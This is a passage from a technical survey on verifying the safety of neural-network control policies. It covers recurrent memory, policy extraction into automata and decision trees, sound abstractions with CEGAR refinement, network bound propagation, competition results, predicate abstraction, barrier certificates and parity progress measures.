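The problem becomes harder only when the bit-level requirements are included and the checker receives the number of bits as a separate input. The numeral 1,000,000 has only seven digits, but a network that computes with a million bits per number has a vast number of possible inputs. For a network already stored in 8 bits, the problem is equally hard as for exact numbers. Alsmann and colleagues leave open the exact complexity for general floating-point arithmetic when the number of bits is given separately. Their results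 are still good news for tool builders, because a solver for the arithmetic that the machine uses need not face a harder class of problem than today's solvers for idealised real numbers.

Computer scientists used to add a stronger claim, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some c > 0 every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for puzzles with n variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released proofs that it is false. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(n·log log n/√log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, which is less than 2^(cn) for every c > 0 once n is large enough. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof, which Cook describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

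Arguments that use this hypothesis to show that network verification must take exponential time have therefore lost their premise, though Fortnow notes that their conclusions may still be true. The NP-completeness, PSPACE-completeness and undecidability results still stand because they don't depend on the hypothesis. The new algorithm doesn't help engineers. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer.

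### Policies that remember

Memory can make the exact check infeasible even when the environment is tiny. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its state vector, and updates it after every observation. This vector is part of the closed loop's state, and a vector of a hundred 32-bit numbers can take 2³²⁰⁰ values, about 10⁹⁶³.

With exact arithmetic, the question becomes undecidable again, even in an environment with two states, "safe" and "unsafe", and two actions, "wait" and "press the button". Waiting changes nothing, and pressing the button leads to the unsafe state. The policy can be one of Siegelmann and Sontag's networks that runs a program in its state vector, waits while the program is running, and presses the button if the program stops. Deciding whether such an agent is safe means solving the halting problem.

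A search can still finish if the network reaches only a few different vectors. For example, a policy for the corridor might go right until the robot first slides two cells, and then go left forever. This policy needs one bit of memory, so the closed loop has at most ten states. A recurrent network trained to behave this way might represent the bit by two vectors, and then the search soon runs out of new states. Its vector might instead drift a little at every step, and then the search keeps finding new states that all lead to the same actions.

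A fixed window of past observations is easier to handle. Some agents feed the last k observations to a feedforward network, so their memory has at most one value for each possible sequence of k observations. That number is finite but grows quickly with k. The sepsis model from the previous section has 717 states, so a policy that saw the last four states instead of only the current one could face up to 717⁴ combinations, or about 260 billion.

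The memory of an agent that runs on a language model is its context, which is the text the model receives before it produces the next token (a word or a piece of one). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts of 1,000 tokens, and many models now accept far longer ones.

Nearly all of those contexts are gibberish that no agent will ever see, but the number that can occur also grows fast. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb could check language models on the 17 states of Frozen Lake because they built each prompt from the current state alone. Suppose each prompt also included all earlier moves. The ice can send the agent in three directions at each move, so 20 moves could produce up to 3²⁰ different records, or about 3.5 billion. At one second per answer, getting the model's action for every record would take 110 years.

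If an agent can write files and read them later, its state includes the contents of those files as well as its context. With unlimited storage, the files serve as a Turing machine's tape, and a finite context no longer guarantees a finite number of states.

### Extracting a smaller model

Most of these memory states probably don't affect what the agent does. If a small machine behaves the same way as the network, a model checker can search the small machine instead.

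Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extract finite automata from recurrent networks that read a sequence of symbols and accept or reject it. A finite automaton is a machine that moves between finitely many states as it reads its input. For an agent, the symbols could be observations, and accepting could mean that the agent brakes next.

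The method builds on L*, an algorithm by Dana Angluin that learns an automaton by asking a teacher two types of question. A membership query asks whether the teacher accepts a particular sequence. L* puts two sequences in the same state of its automaton until it finds a continuation that the teacher accepts after one but not the other. Once the automaton is complete, L* makes an equivalence query, which asks whether the automaton accepts exactly the sequences that the teacher accepts. If it doesn't, the teacher must supply a sequence on which the automaton is wrong.

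The program answers a membership query by running the trained network on the sequence. Equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many sequences. Weiss and colleagues answer them with a second, rough model of the network, in which each state stands for a group of similar state vectors. When the automaton and the rough model classify a sequence differently, the program runs the network to find out which is wrong. If the automaton is wrong, L* receives the sequence as a counterexample. If the rough model is wrong, the program splits one of the groups.

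They report that this yields accurate automata efficiently, even from networks with large state vectors. But when the automaton and the rough model agree, both may still differ from the network, because a group can contain vectors that later lead to different results. No method can remove this doubt for all networks, because some recurrent networks count, for example by accepting a sequence only if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. An automaton with k states must be in the same state for two of the counts from 0 to k, so no finite automaton matches such a network on every sequence.

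For policies without memory, researchers often extract a decision tree, which applies a series of tests such as "is the speed above 5?" and ends each path with an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani et al., 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains such a tree to imitate a network.

1. Let the network control the agent and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
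2. Train a tree on these records.
3. Let the tree control the agent. In every state that it visits, record the action that the network would have taken.
4. Add the new records to the old ones, train another tree, and repeat from step 3.
5. Return the tree that performs best.

The third step is necessary because a tree that makes a small mistake may end up in states that the network never visits, where the original records don't help. To use the tree's limited number of questions on decisions that matter, VIPER also gives more weight to states where a bad action would greatly reduce the reward. It calculates these weights from the network's estimates of future reward or, if the network outputs only probabilities, from their logarithms.

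Bastani and colleagues used VIPER to obtain a tree for a simplified version of the video game Pong and proved that it never loses. They also obtained one that provably keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than those of the method it extends, but that other trees balance size and performance better. VIPER's trees can also grow too deep for people to follow their decisions, according to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but a computer can still follow them, which is what matters for a proof.

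A tree is easier to analyse than a network because each path assigns one action to a whole box of inputs. Some safety questions remain undecidable, though. Schilling and Zimmermann have also built two-counter machines with decision trees in place of networks, using only tests of the form "is x at most c?". Extraction makes the policy's actions easy for the model checker to work out, but it doesn't reduce the number of environment states.

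### Why the proof doesn't carry over

Suppose an engineer extracts a tree from policy B, the unsafe policy in the corridor, and gets "go right if the cell number is below 2, otherwise go left". This tree is policy A, which agrees with policy B in cells 0, 1 and 3. A model checker correctly proves that the tree never enters the pit, but the original network still goes right in cell 2 and falls in.

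The second premise fails here because the graph contains the tree's actions instead of the network's. Even if the tree and the network agree in most states, the few where they differ may lie on the agent's route, as the taxi network's mistakes did. The tree can therefore hide the network's mistakes. It can also introduce new ones, so a counterexample found in the tree may be impossible for the network. The engineer can check this by replaying the counterexample with the network in control.

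The simplest repair is to deploy the tree instead of the network. The certificate then covers the policy that controls the agent, and any difference between the tree and the network can affect only performance. VIPER's trees are meant to be used this way. This works best when the inputs are a few meaningful numbers, such as the position and speed of a ball. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* notes that when the input is a camera image, many methods first use a neural network to find the objects in it. The tree's certificate then holds only if that network reports the objects correctly, so a network still has to be verified.

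An engineer who wants to keep the original network has to prove a bound on how far it disagrees with the tree. Choosing the same action as the tree in every state the tree can reach is enough. Both policies start in the same states and make the same move at each step, so they reach the same states, whatever the network does elsewhere.

Each path through the tree gives one part of this proof. If a path ends with "brake" for all distances below 12 metres and speeds above 5 metres per second, a solver has to show that the network also brakes for every input in that box. The solver therefore answers the NP-complete question about a single decision once for each path, which can be slow but doesn't involve long runs.

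If the solver can't prove agreement for some box, the engineer can allow both actions there and check the closed loop again with the added arrows. In the corridor, allowing both actions in cell 0 adds only an arrow from cell 0 to itself. The check still succeeds, and it now covers every network that matches the tree in cells 1, 2 and 3. Allowing both actions in cell 2 adds the arrow to the pit, and the check fails. For policies that output a number, such as a steering angle, the engineer instead needs a bound ε on how far the network's output can differ from the tree's. The model must then include every result of steering within ε of the tree's angle.

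Testing can't replace this proof. If the tree and the network agree on a million randomly chosen states, we can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on fewer than about three states in a million. An agent that makes ten decisions per second, and meets states in the same proportions as the test, could still depart from the tree about once every nine hours.

With recurrent networks, a proof of agreement must cover sequences of any length, because the automaton and the network can agree on the first thousand observations and differ on the next one. The engineer needs to assign a region of state vectors to each state of the automaton and prove that, for every vector in a region, the network outputs the automaton's action and each observation leads to a vector in the region of the automaton's next state. Both conditions are again questions about one step of the network. Finding suitable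 regions is the difficult part, and none exist for a network that counts without limit.

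## Finite abstractions that keep the proof sound

Unlike extraction, which simplifies the policy, an abstraction keeps the original network and groups the states. Each abstract state stands for a set of original states, such as all speeds between 10 and 20 metres per second, so a search through finitely many abstract states can cover infinitely many original ones. This restores the first premise of the argument for a certificate, provided that the arrows between abstract states cover every transition the closed loop can make.

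### Why extra arrows do no harm

An abstraction is sound for "never unsafe" if it meets three conditions.

1. Every initial state belongs to an abstract state marked as initial.
2. If the closed loop has an arrow from s to s′, then every abstract state that contains s has an arrow to some abstract state that contains s′.
3. Every abstract state that contains an unsafe state has the label "unsafe".

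If no path in such an abstraction leads from an initial abstract state to an unsafe one, then no run of the closed loop reaches an unsafe state. Suppose that a run s₀, s₁, …, sₜ ends in an unsafe state. By condition 1, some initial abstract state a₀ contains s₀. By condition 2, a₀ has an arrow to some a₁ that contains s₁, a₁ has an arrow to some a₂ that contains s₂, and so on up to some aₜ that contains sₜ. By condition 3, aₜ is labelled "unsafe". The abstraction therefore has a path from a₀ to an unsafe abstract state, which contradicts the assumption.

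The conditions allow arrows that match no real move. Such arrows can't hide a real run, but they can create paths that no real run follows. A result of "safe" is therefore reliable, but a path to an unsafe abstract state may be spurious (a false alarm). For example, suppose an abstraction merges cell 3 of the corridor with the pit in cell 4. Condition 3 labels the merged state "unsafe". Under policy A the robot can move from cell 1 to cell 3, so the abstraction contains a path to an unsafe state, although the robot never falls.

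The same argument works for every mu-calculus formula that uses □ but not ◇, because these formulas express properties of all runs of the system, and each run has a counterpart in the abstraction.

If the closed loop is safe, two abstract states are always enough to prove it. One contains every reachable state, the other contains the rest, and no transition leads from the first to the second. This doesn't conflict with the undecidability results in the previous section, because there may be no known way to compute the set of reachable states. Engineers therefore start with simple shapes, such as intervals and boxes, and find out how many they need.

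### A network with two units

Suppose the state is a single number x, and the safe range is 1 to 9. The policy is a network with two ReLU units that outputs u = relu(5 − x) − relu(x − 5). The next state is x′ = x + 0.5u + w, where the environment can choose any disturbance w between −1 and 1. The system can start anywhere in the safe range.

We first divide the safe range into the intervals [1, 5] and [5, 9]. To find the arrows from [5, 9], a program bounds the network's output. The first unit outputs 0 there and the second outputs between 0 and 4, so u lies between −4 and 0. Combining the extremes gives a smallest possible x′ of 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 and a largest of 9 + 0 + 1 = 10. Since 10 is unsafe, the program draws an arrow from [5, 9] to "unsafe". The interval [1, 5] leads to [0, 8], and since 0 is unsafe, it also gets an arrow to "unsafe".

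Both alarms are false. The value 10 combines x = 9 with u = 0, but the network outputs −4 when x = 9. The two units together compute u = 5 − x, so x′ = 0.5x + 2.5 + w, and the interval [5, 9] leads to [4, 8]. The program overestimated the range because it bounded x and u separately, ignoring that u depends on x.

Four intervals of width 2 reduce the error enough.

| Interval | Bounds on u | Computed next states | Actual next states |
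|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3] | [2, 4] | [1, 6] | [2, 5] |
| [3, 5] | [0, 2] | [2, 7] | [3, 6] |
| [5, 7] | [−2, 0] | [3, 8] | [4, 7] |
| [7, 9] | [−4, −2] | [4, 9] | [5, 8] |

All the computed ranges stay within [1, 9], so no arrow leads to "unsafe", and x stays safe forever. For an interval of width d, the computed range extends d/2 too far on each side. The actual successors of the safe range are [2, 8], which leaves a margin of 1 on each side, so intervals of width 2 are just narrow enough. Three equal intervals, each of width 8/3, would still cause false alarms.

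We don't know in advance how fine the division must be, so a program can start with a coarse abstraction and search for a path to "unsafe". If it finds one, it checks whether a real run follows that path. If a real run does, the system is unsafe. Otherwise, the program splits an abstract state on the path and searches again. In the example, it looks for an x in [5, 9] and a disturbance w that make x′ greater than 9, finds none, and splits the interval. This method is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking* (Grumberg, 2022) compares it with a more general method that also handles formulas with ◇.

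### Formulas with ◇ and the answer "don't know"

Extra arrows can make a formula with ◇ true when it should be false. For instance, "some run stays safe forever" could become true because of a run that exists only in the abstraction. For such formulas, an abstraction needs two types of arrow. A may arrow from a to b means that some state in a might have an arrow to a state in b. A must arrow from a to b means that every state in a has an arrow to some state in b.

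In the corridor under policy B, the robot can move from cell 1 to cell 2 or 3, and from cell 2 to cell 3 or the pit. If we merge cells 1 and 2 into one abstract state M, then M has may arrows to itself, to cell 3 and to the pit. Only the arrow to cell 3 is also a must arrow, because the robot can make that move from both cells.

To evaluate a formula, a program can solve two parity games on this abstraction.

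- In the game that tests for "true", Verifier can use only must arrows at ◇, while Refuter can use all may arrows at □. If Verifier wins, the formula is true in the original system.
- In the game that tests for "false", Refuter can use only must arrows at □, while Verifier can use all may arrows at ◇. If Refuter wins, the formula is false in the original system.

If neither test succeeds, the answer is "don't know". "Some run stays safe forever" is true in cell 0, because must arrows lead from cell 0 to M, from M to cell 3 and from cell 3 back to M. For "never unsafe", the answer is "don't know", because the test for "true" fails when Refuter reaches the pit along a may arrow, and the test for "false" fails because no must arrow leads there. Splitting M back into cells 1 and 2 turns the arrow from cell 2 to the pit into a must arrow. Refuter then wins the second game, so the answer becomes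 "false".

In *Don't Know in the µ-Calculus*, Grumberg, Lange and colleagues introduced a three-valued game for the full mu-calculus and used the cause of each "don't know" to decide how to refine the abstraction. On a finite system, refinement always ends with "true" or "false", because in the worst case it continues until every abstract state is a single original state. The same group's later paper, *When not losing is better than winning* (2007), based refinement on non-losing strategies. After a "don't know", each player has a strategy that avoids defeat, and the two strategies together can be used to find the arrows to examine. In the corridor, that is the arrow from M to the pit.

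For an infinite system, there may be no finite abstraction that can prove a true property. Suppose a counter can start at any whole number and falls by 1 at each move until it reaches 0. "Some run reaches 0" is true from every starting number. A finite abstraction has to put infinitely many numbers into one abstract state. A chain of k must arrows from that state to 0 would mean that all those numbers reach 0 in exactly k moves, which is impossible.

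Dams and Namjoshi (2004) proved in *The Existence of Finite Abstractions for Branching Time Model Checking* that the abstraction frameworks of the time were incomplete in this way for formulas with ◇, including those that mix ◇ and □. They proposed a framework that is complete for the whole mu-calculus. Its main new feature is a focus operation, which replaces an abstract state with a set of more precise ones during the check. Their theorem guarantees that a finite abstraction exists whenever the formula is true, but it doesn't provide an algorithm that always finds one.

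"Never unsafe" contains no ◇, so a safety certificate needs only may arrows. The hard part is computing them for a real network.

### Bounding the output of a network

To decide whether to draw an arrow, a program must find out which actions the network can choose anywhere in an abstract state. This is the NP-complete question about a single decision from the previous section. The program doesn't always need an exact answer, because if it can't rule out an arrow in the available time, it can draw the arrow and the abstraction stays sound. Marzari and colleagues describe methods ranging from exact integer programming to faster approximations.

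The fastest method is interval propagation, which computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the upper bound uses the upper bounds of inputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of inputs with negative weights. A ReLU unit turns the bounds l and h into relu(l) and relu(h). This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but it treats the units in each layer as if they were independent, the same mistake that caused the false alarms above. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, also covers more precise shapes, such as polyhedra, which can represent how several quantities depend on one another.

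Linear bound propagation keeps some of these connections by bounding each unit between two linear functions of the network's input. Suppose the value z entering a ReLU unit lies between l < 0 and h > 0. Then:

αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l)

The lower bound holds for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the example, if we treat the whole safe range [1, 9] as one interval, the values entering both units lie between −4 and 4, so the upper line is z/2 + 2. With α = 1, the first unit outputs at least 5 − x, and the second outputs at most (x − 5)/2 + 2. Subtracting gives u ≥ 5.5 − 1.5x, so x′ ≥ 0.25x + 1.75, which is at least 2 on the safe range. By symmetry, x′ is at most 8.

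| Method, with [1, 9] as one interval | Computed next states |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds on x and u | [−2, 12] |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | [0, 10] |
| Linear bounds, α = 1/2 | [1, 9] |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | [2, 8] |

The last row is the exact answer, so a single interval is enough to prove safety when the slopes are well chosen. Because every slope from 0 to 1 is sound, a program can try to improve the slopes without risking a wrong proof. The tool α,β-CROWN does this by gradient ascent on a graphics processor.

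If the bounds are still too loose, the program can split the problem, an approach called branch and bound. It either cuts the set of inputs into smaller boxes or treats the cases where a ReLU unit is active and inactive separately. It bounds each case, drops those it has proved and splits the rest again. In the example, splitting the second unit separates x ≤ 5 from x ≥ 5, and the network is linear on each side. In the worst case, the program must check every pattern of active units.

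Integer programming expresses the two cases of a unit with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. For y = relu(z), with z between l and h, the constraints are:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ hδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

The constraints force y to equal z when δ = 1 and to equal 0 when δ = 0. A solver can then search for a concrete state in one abstract state whose successor lies in another. SMT solvers, which combine logical reasoning with arithmetic, can run the same search and also handle conditions such as "the gripper is closed or the speed is below 3".

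Many of these tools descend from Reluplex (2017), which extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to ReLU units. The solver lets some units temporarily violate y = relu(z), repairs them one by one, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs keep failing. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 units each, some tests took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes its own network, with three layers of 600 units, as too large for the verifiers of the time.

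VNN-COMP, the annual competition that still uses these tests, now allows less than two minutes for each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each incorrect one. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100. The table shows the four leading tools.

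| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

The best tools combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound. Vibecheck's developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning they had an AI write it.

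The last column includes cases where a tool reported a violation but gave no valid counterexample, so not all of these errors were false claims of safety. A false claim of safety would be serious for a certificate, because it would make the program leave out an arrow that belongs in the abstraction. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require every tool to supply a proof that other software can check.

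The networks in the competition are much larger than those of 2017 and include image classifiers with 17 or more convolutional layers, but each test usually covers only tiny changes to one image. Even so, in 60,000 such tests of networks trained to be robust, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 5 percent within 1,000 seconds. For the hardest network, it failed to finish 14 percent.

Another way to simplify the problem is to change the policy. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) trains a network that takes the abstract state as input, so it outputs the same action for every original state that the abstract state covers. Running the network once therefore gives the exact action, as in the rounded version of ACAS Xu, and only the environment's response still needs bounds.

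### Dividing states by predicates

Predicate abstraction groups states by conditions, called predicates, such as x = 7 or x ≤ y. Two states belong to the same abstract state if they satisfy the same predicates. This can avoid the wasted effort of using equal-sized boxes where the policy behaves the same over a large region. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) applies the method to closed loops with neural policies and bounded integer state variables. For each possible arrow from one abstract state to another, an SMT solver looks for a state in the first where the network chooses the arrow's action and that action leads to the second.

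Each of these queries contains only one copy of the network. A solver that searches directly for an unsafe run of 20 steps needs 20 copies, and its running time can become impractically long. With too few predicates, each abstract state covers a large region in which the network's behaviour is hard to analyse, but adding too many makes the number of abstract states unmanageable.

At first the researchers chose the predicates by hand. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated this step with CEGAR in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. Their program starts with no predicates and refines the abstraction whenever it finds a path to an unsafe abstract state.

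1. It checks whether the environment allows the actions on that path, ignoring the policy. If not, it adds predicates that rule the path out.
2. If the environment allows them, the program takes one matching run and evaluates the network in each of its states. If the network chooses every action on the run, the policy is unsafe.
3. If the network chooses a different action in some state s, the abstraction must contain another state t, in the same abstract state as s, where the network does choose the required action. The program adds predicates that separate s from t.

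For example, suppose the path requires the agent to brake, but the run arrives at speed 3, where the network doesn't brake, although it does at speed 8. The program then adds the predicate "speed < 8". Every refinement separates states that were grouped together, so on a finite system the program eventually gives a definite answer.

Vinzent and colleagues tested 27 policies that stacked blocks, slid tiles or drove a truck. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. Within the 12-hour limit, the program proved 14 policies safe, found unsafe runs for six and left seven undecided. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv found unsafe runs for the same six, sometimes much faster, but proved none of the policies safe.

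The proofs ranged from one that took 9 seconds and 19 predicates to one that took almost 12 hours and 128 predicates. Larger networks were usually slower to verify. With six blocks, a proof took four minutes for a network with 16 units per layer and 99 minutes for one with 64. These networks are small by today's standards, so the results show that the method works, but not that it scales to the policies engineers would most like to certify.

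If an action has random outcomes, the method can instead bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, computed lower and upper bounds with no limit on the number of steps. On 16 of 32 test cases, the bounds were at most five percentage points apart. For example, one policy for stacking four blocks had a failure probability between 37 and 41 percent. Storm and four other probabilistic model checkers, given the network translated into their input languages, solved only one case between them.

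Edoardo Bacci and David Parker developed an earlier probabilistic abstraction for policies in continuous state spaces. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studied agents with random faults, and *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended the method to networks that choose their actions at random. Each abstract state is a polyhedron, and integer programming gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of each action within it. If these bounds are too far apart, the method splits the polyhedron.

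Suppose a policy brakes with probability 0.90 in some states of a polyhedron and 0.99 in others, and the agent crashes if it fails to brake on two consecutive steps. The abstraction has to use the worst case both times, which gives a crash probability of at most 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If the agent visits only the states where it brakes with probability 0.99, the true figure is 0.01 percent, so the bound is sound but a hundred times too high. The bound also covers only a fixed number of steps, k, because the method unfolds the abstraction only that far from the initial states.

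### How errors grow over many steps

A program can build the abstract states step by step instead of fixing them in advance. For each step, it computes a box that contains every state the closed loop might be in, using the box from the previous step. This avoids dividing regions that the agent never visits, but the error in each box carries over into the next.

Suppose the two-unit network starts at exactly x = 5, and the program bounds x and u separately.

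| Step | Computed range | Actual range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [5, 5] | [5, 5] |
| 1 | [4, 6] | [4, 6] |
| 2 | [2.5, 7.5] | [3.5, 6.5] |
| 3 | [0.25, 9.75] | [3.25, 6.75] |

The third step produces a false alarm. The computed width after t steps is 4(1.5ᵗ − 1), which exceeds 13,000 after 20 steps, whereas the actual width never exceeds 4. The four fixed intervals keep errors from building up this way because every step starts from the same intervals and leads back to them.

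Even perfect knowledge of the network doesn't prevent all errors of this type. Suppose a system rotates an upright square by 45 degrees at each step, and the program encloses the result in the smallest upright box. That box is √2 times as wide as the square. At the next step the program rotates the box instead of the square, so the new box is twice as wide as the original square. After eight steps, the real square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

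Modern tools therefore use shapes that record how the current state depends on the starting state. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four such tools on 12 benchmarks in which a network controls a system described by differential equations. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, curved shapes described by polynomials. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models, each a polynomial with a bound on its error.

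| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | undecided | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds its altitude | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, standard network | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
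| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust network | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
| Spacecraft docks within its speed limit | undecided | no result | undecided |

All the proofs cover at most a few tens of seconds of operation, so none by itself shows that a system is never unsafe. The networks have no more than a thousand units. In the docking task, simulations look stable, but the set of reachable states that CORA computes grows until it is useless. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent decisions also make proofs harder. In a pole-balancing task, the network acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA proved the requirement only after the range of starting states was cut to 40 percent of its original width in each of the four dimensions, which leaves less than 3 percent of the original volume.

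Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, shows why an abstraction must never omit an arrow. A network advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot can follow most of the advice with any of three accelerations. Some tools can't follow all the choices, so the rules let them assume that the pilot always picks either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For one initial rate of descent, 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stay apart under the first assumption and found a near-collision under the second. The proof is correct under its assumption, but it doesn't show that the aircraft stay apart when the pilot is free to choose.

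The remaining tool, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals, which gives a different closed loop. On a simple pendulum, immrax found a failure where the other three tools proved that the controller meets its requirement.

### Why the number of boxes explodes

Dividing the starting states into smaller boxes reduces the errors, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables, as the number of states in a finite model does. Splitting each of d variables into k intervals gives kᵈ boxes. The two-unit network needed four intervals for its single variable. Four intervals for each of the quadrotor's 12 variables would give about 17 million boxes, and ten would give 10¹². Computing the arrows for 10¹² boxes would take more than 300 years at a hundred boxes per second.

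Each box can also have a huge number of arrows. If the computed set of next states is three boxes wide in each of the 12 dimensions, the box needs arrows to 3¹², or about 530,000, boxes. Halving the width of the boxes in every dimension multiplies the total number of boxes by 4,096.

Tools avoid much of this computation by dividing only the variables that matter. In the quadrotor task, six of the 12 variables start at known values. CROWN-Reach divided only four of the other six and needed 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach proved the requirement only for a starting range one hundredth as wide in each of the six uncertain variables, a trillionth of the original volume.

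Training can also reduce the number of boxes. In the obstacle task, the standard and robust networks have the same architecture, but the robust one learned from sets of states instead of single points. CROWN-Reach needed 640 boxes to verify the standard network and 25 for the robust one.

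## Proofs that do not list the states: invariants and progress measures

The proof for the two-unit network divided the range from 1 to 9 into four intervals, but its conclusion was only that no move leads out of the whole range. Someone who suspects this in advance can prove it directly, without dividing the range. The same idea can work for systems with many variables, where a search would need too many boxes.

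### One set instead of many rounds

The greatest fixpoint of a monotone operation F contains every set T with T ⊆ F(T), so an engineer can prove that a state belongs to the fixpoint by finding one such set that contains the state. For νX.(safe ∧ □X), the set must contain every initial state, contain only safe states, and have no transitions leading out of it.

1. It contains every initial state.
2. It contains only safe states.
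3. No transition leads out of it.

Computer scientists call such a set an inductive invariant. One example is {0, 1, 2, 3} for policy A in the corridor. In an infinite system, a short formula can describe the set, and checking it then means proving a few claims about inequalities.

The set of all safe states often fails the third condition, even when the system is safe. Suppose a car always brakes early enough to stop before a wall. A car one metre from the wall at 100 kilometres per hour hasn't crashed yet, so its state is safe, but the next state isn't. An invariant has to exclude such states, even though the car that brakes early never reaches them. It could require v² ≤ 2bd, where v is the speed, d the distance to the wall and b the deceleration when braking. Finding an extra condition like this is usually the hard part of the proof.

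### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function B that defines the invariant as the set of states where B is zero or more. B must meet three conditions.

1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every initial state x.
2. B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x.
3. If B(x) ≥ 0, then B(x′) ≥ 0 for every possible next state x′.

For the two-unit network, B(x) = 4 − |x − 5| works. It is zero or more exactly when x lies between 1 and 9, so the first two conditions hold. For the third, the next state is x′ = x + 0.5u + w, with u = 5 − x and w between −1 and 1. Subtracting 5 gives:

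x′ − 5 = 0.5(x − 5) + w

|x′ − 5| ≤ 0.5|x − 5| + 1

If x is within 4 of 5, it is within 3 of 5 at the next step, so it stays in the safe range forever. This proof covers infinitely many states and every sequence of disturbances.

The calculation relied on the formula u = 5 − x. A large network has no such simple formula, but bounds on its output can be enough for the proof. If a bounding tool shows only that u is within 2 of 5 − x, the next distance is at most 0.5 × 4 + 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, which is still small enough. The tool has to analyse the network over the whole invariant, but only for one step.

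When time runs continuously, there is no next state, so the third condition instead requires B to be increasing on the boundary, where B is zero. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the state is a point (x₁, x₂) that starts within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe region is a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). A language model proposed a policy and the function B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the unit circle. The starting region lies inside that circle and the unsafe disc lies outside it, so only the boundary condition remains to be proved.

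The equations of motion contain a cosine, and the one suitable solver ran out of time after 30 seconds. The language model then wrote a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step of a mathematical argument. Its third attempt passed the check. Everywhere on the boundary circle, the policy's actions raise B at a rate of at least 1, the cosine term never lowers it, and the remaining term lowers it at a rate of at most 0.7, so B rises at a rate of at least 0.3.

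### Labels that count down

A closed set is not enough to prove a least-fixpoint formula. For "every run reaches cell 3" under policy A, the set T = {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies T ⊆ goal ∨ □T, yet the formula is false because the robot can move between cells 1 and 2 forever. A proof must also show that every run eventually reaches the goal, for example by assigning each state a natural number that falls at every step until then.

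Marcin Jurdziński's parity progress measures extend this idea to the whole mu-calculus. A measure labels positions of the parity game with lists of whole numbers, one number for each odd priority, starting with the highest. Jurdziński and Lazić (2017), in *Succinct progress measures for solving parity games*, state the rule for a move from position v to position w as follows.

- Ignore the numbers for odd priorities below the priority of v.
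- Compare what remains in dictionary order, so that the first difference decides.
- The label of w must not be larger than the label of v. If v has an odd priority, it must be strictly smaller.

If a labelled position belongs to Refuter, every move from it must lead to a labelled position and obey this rule. If it belongs to Verifier, at least one move must do so.

In a small example from the charger game, the robot follows policy A, the charger is in cell 3, and Verifier chooses the moves. The only odd priority is 1, so each label is a single number.

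| Cell | Priority | Label | Verifier's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | to cell 1, label 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | to cell 3, label 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | to cell 1, label 1 |
| 3 (charger) | 2 | 0 | to cell 2, label 2 |

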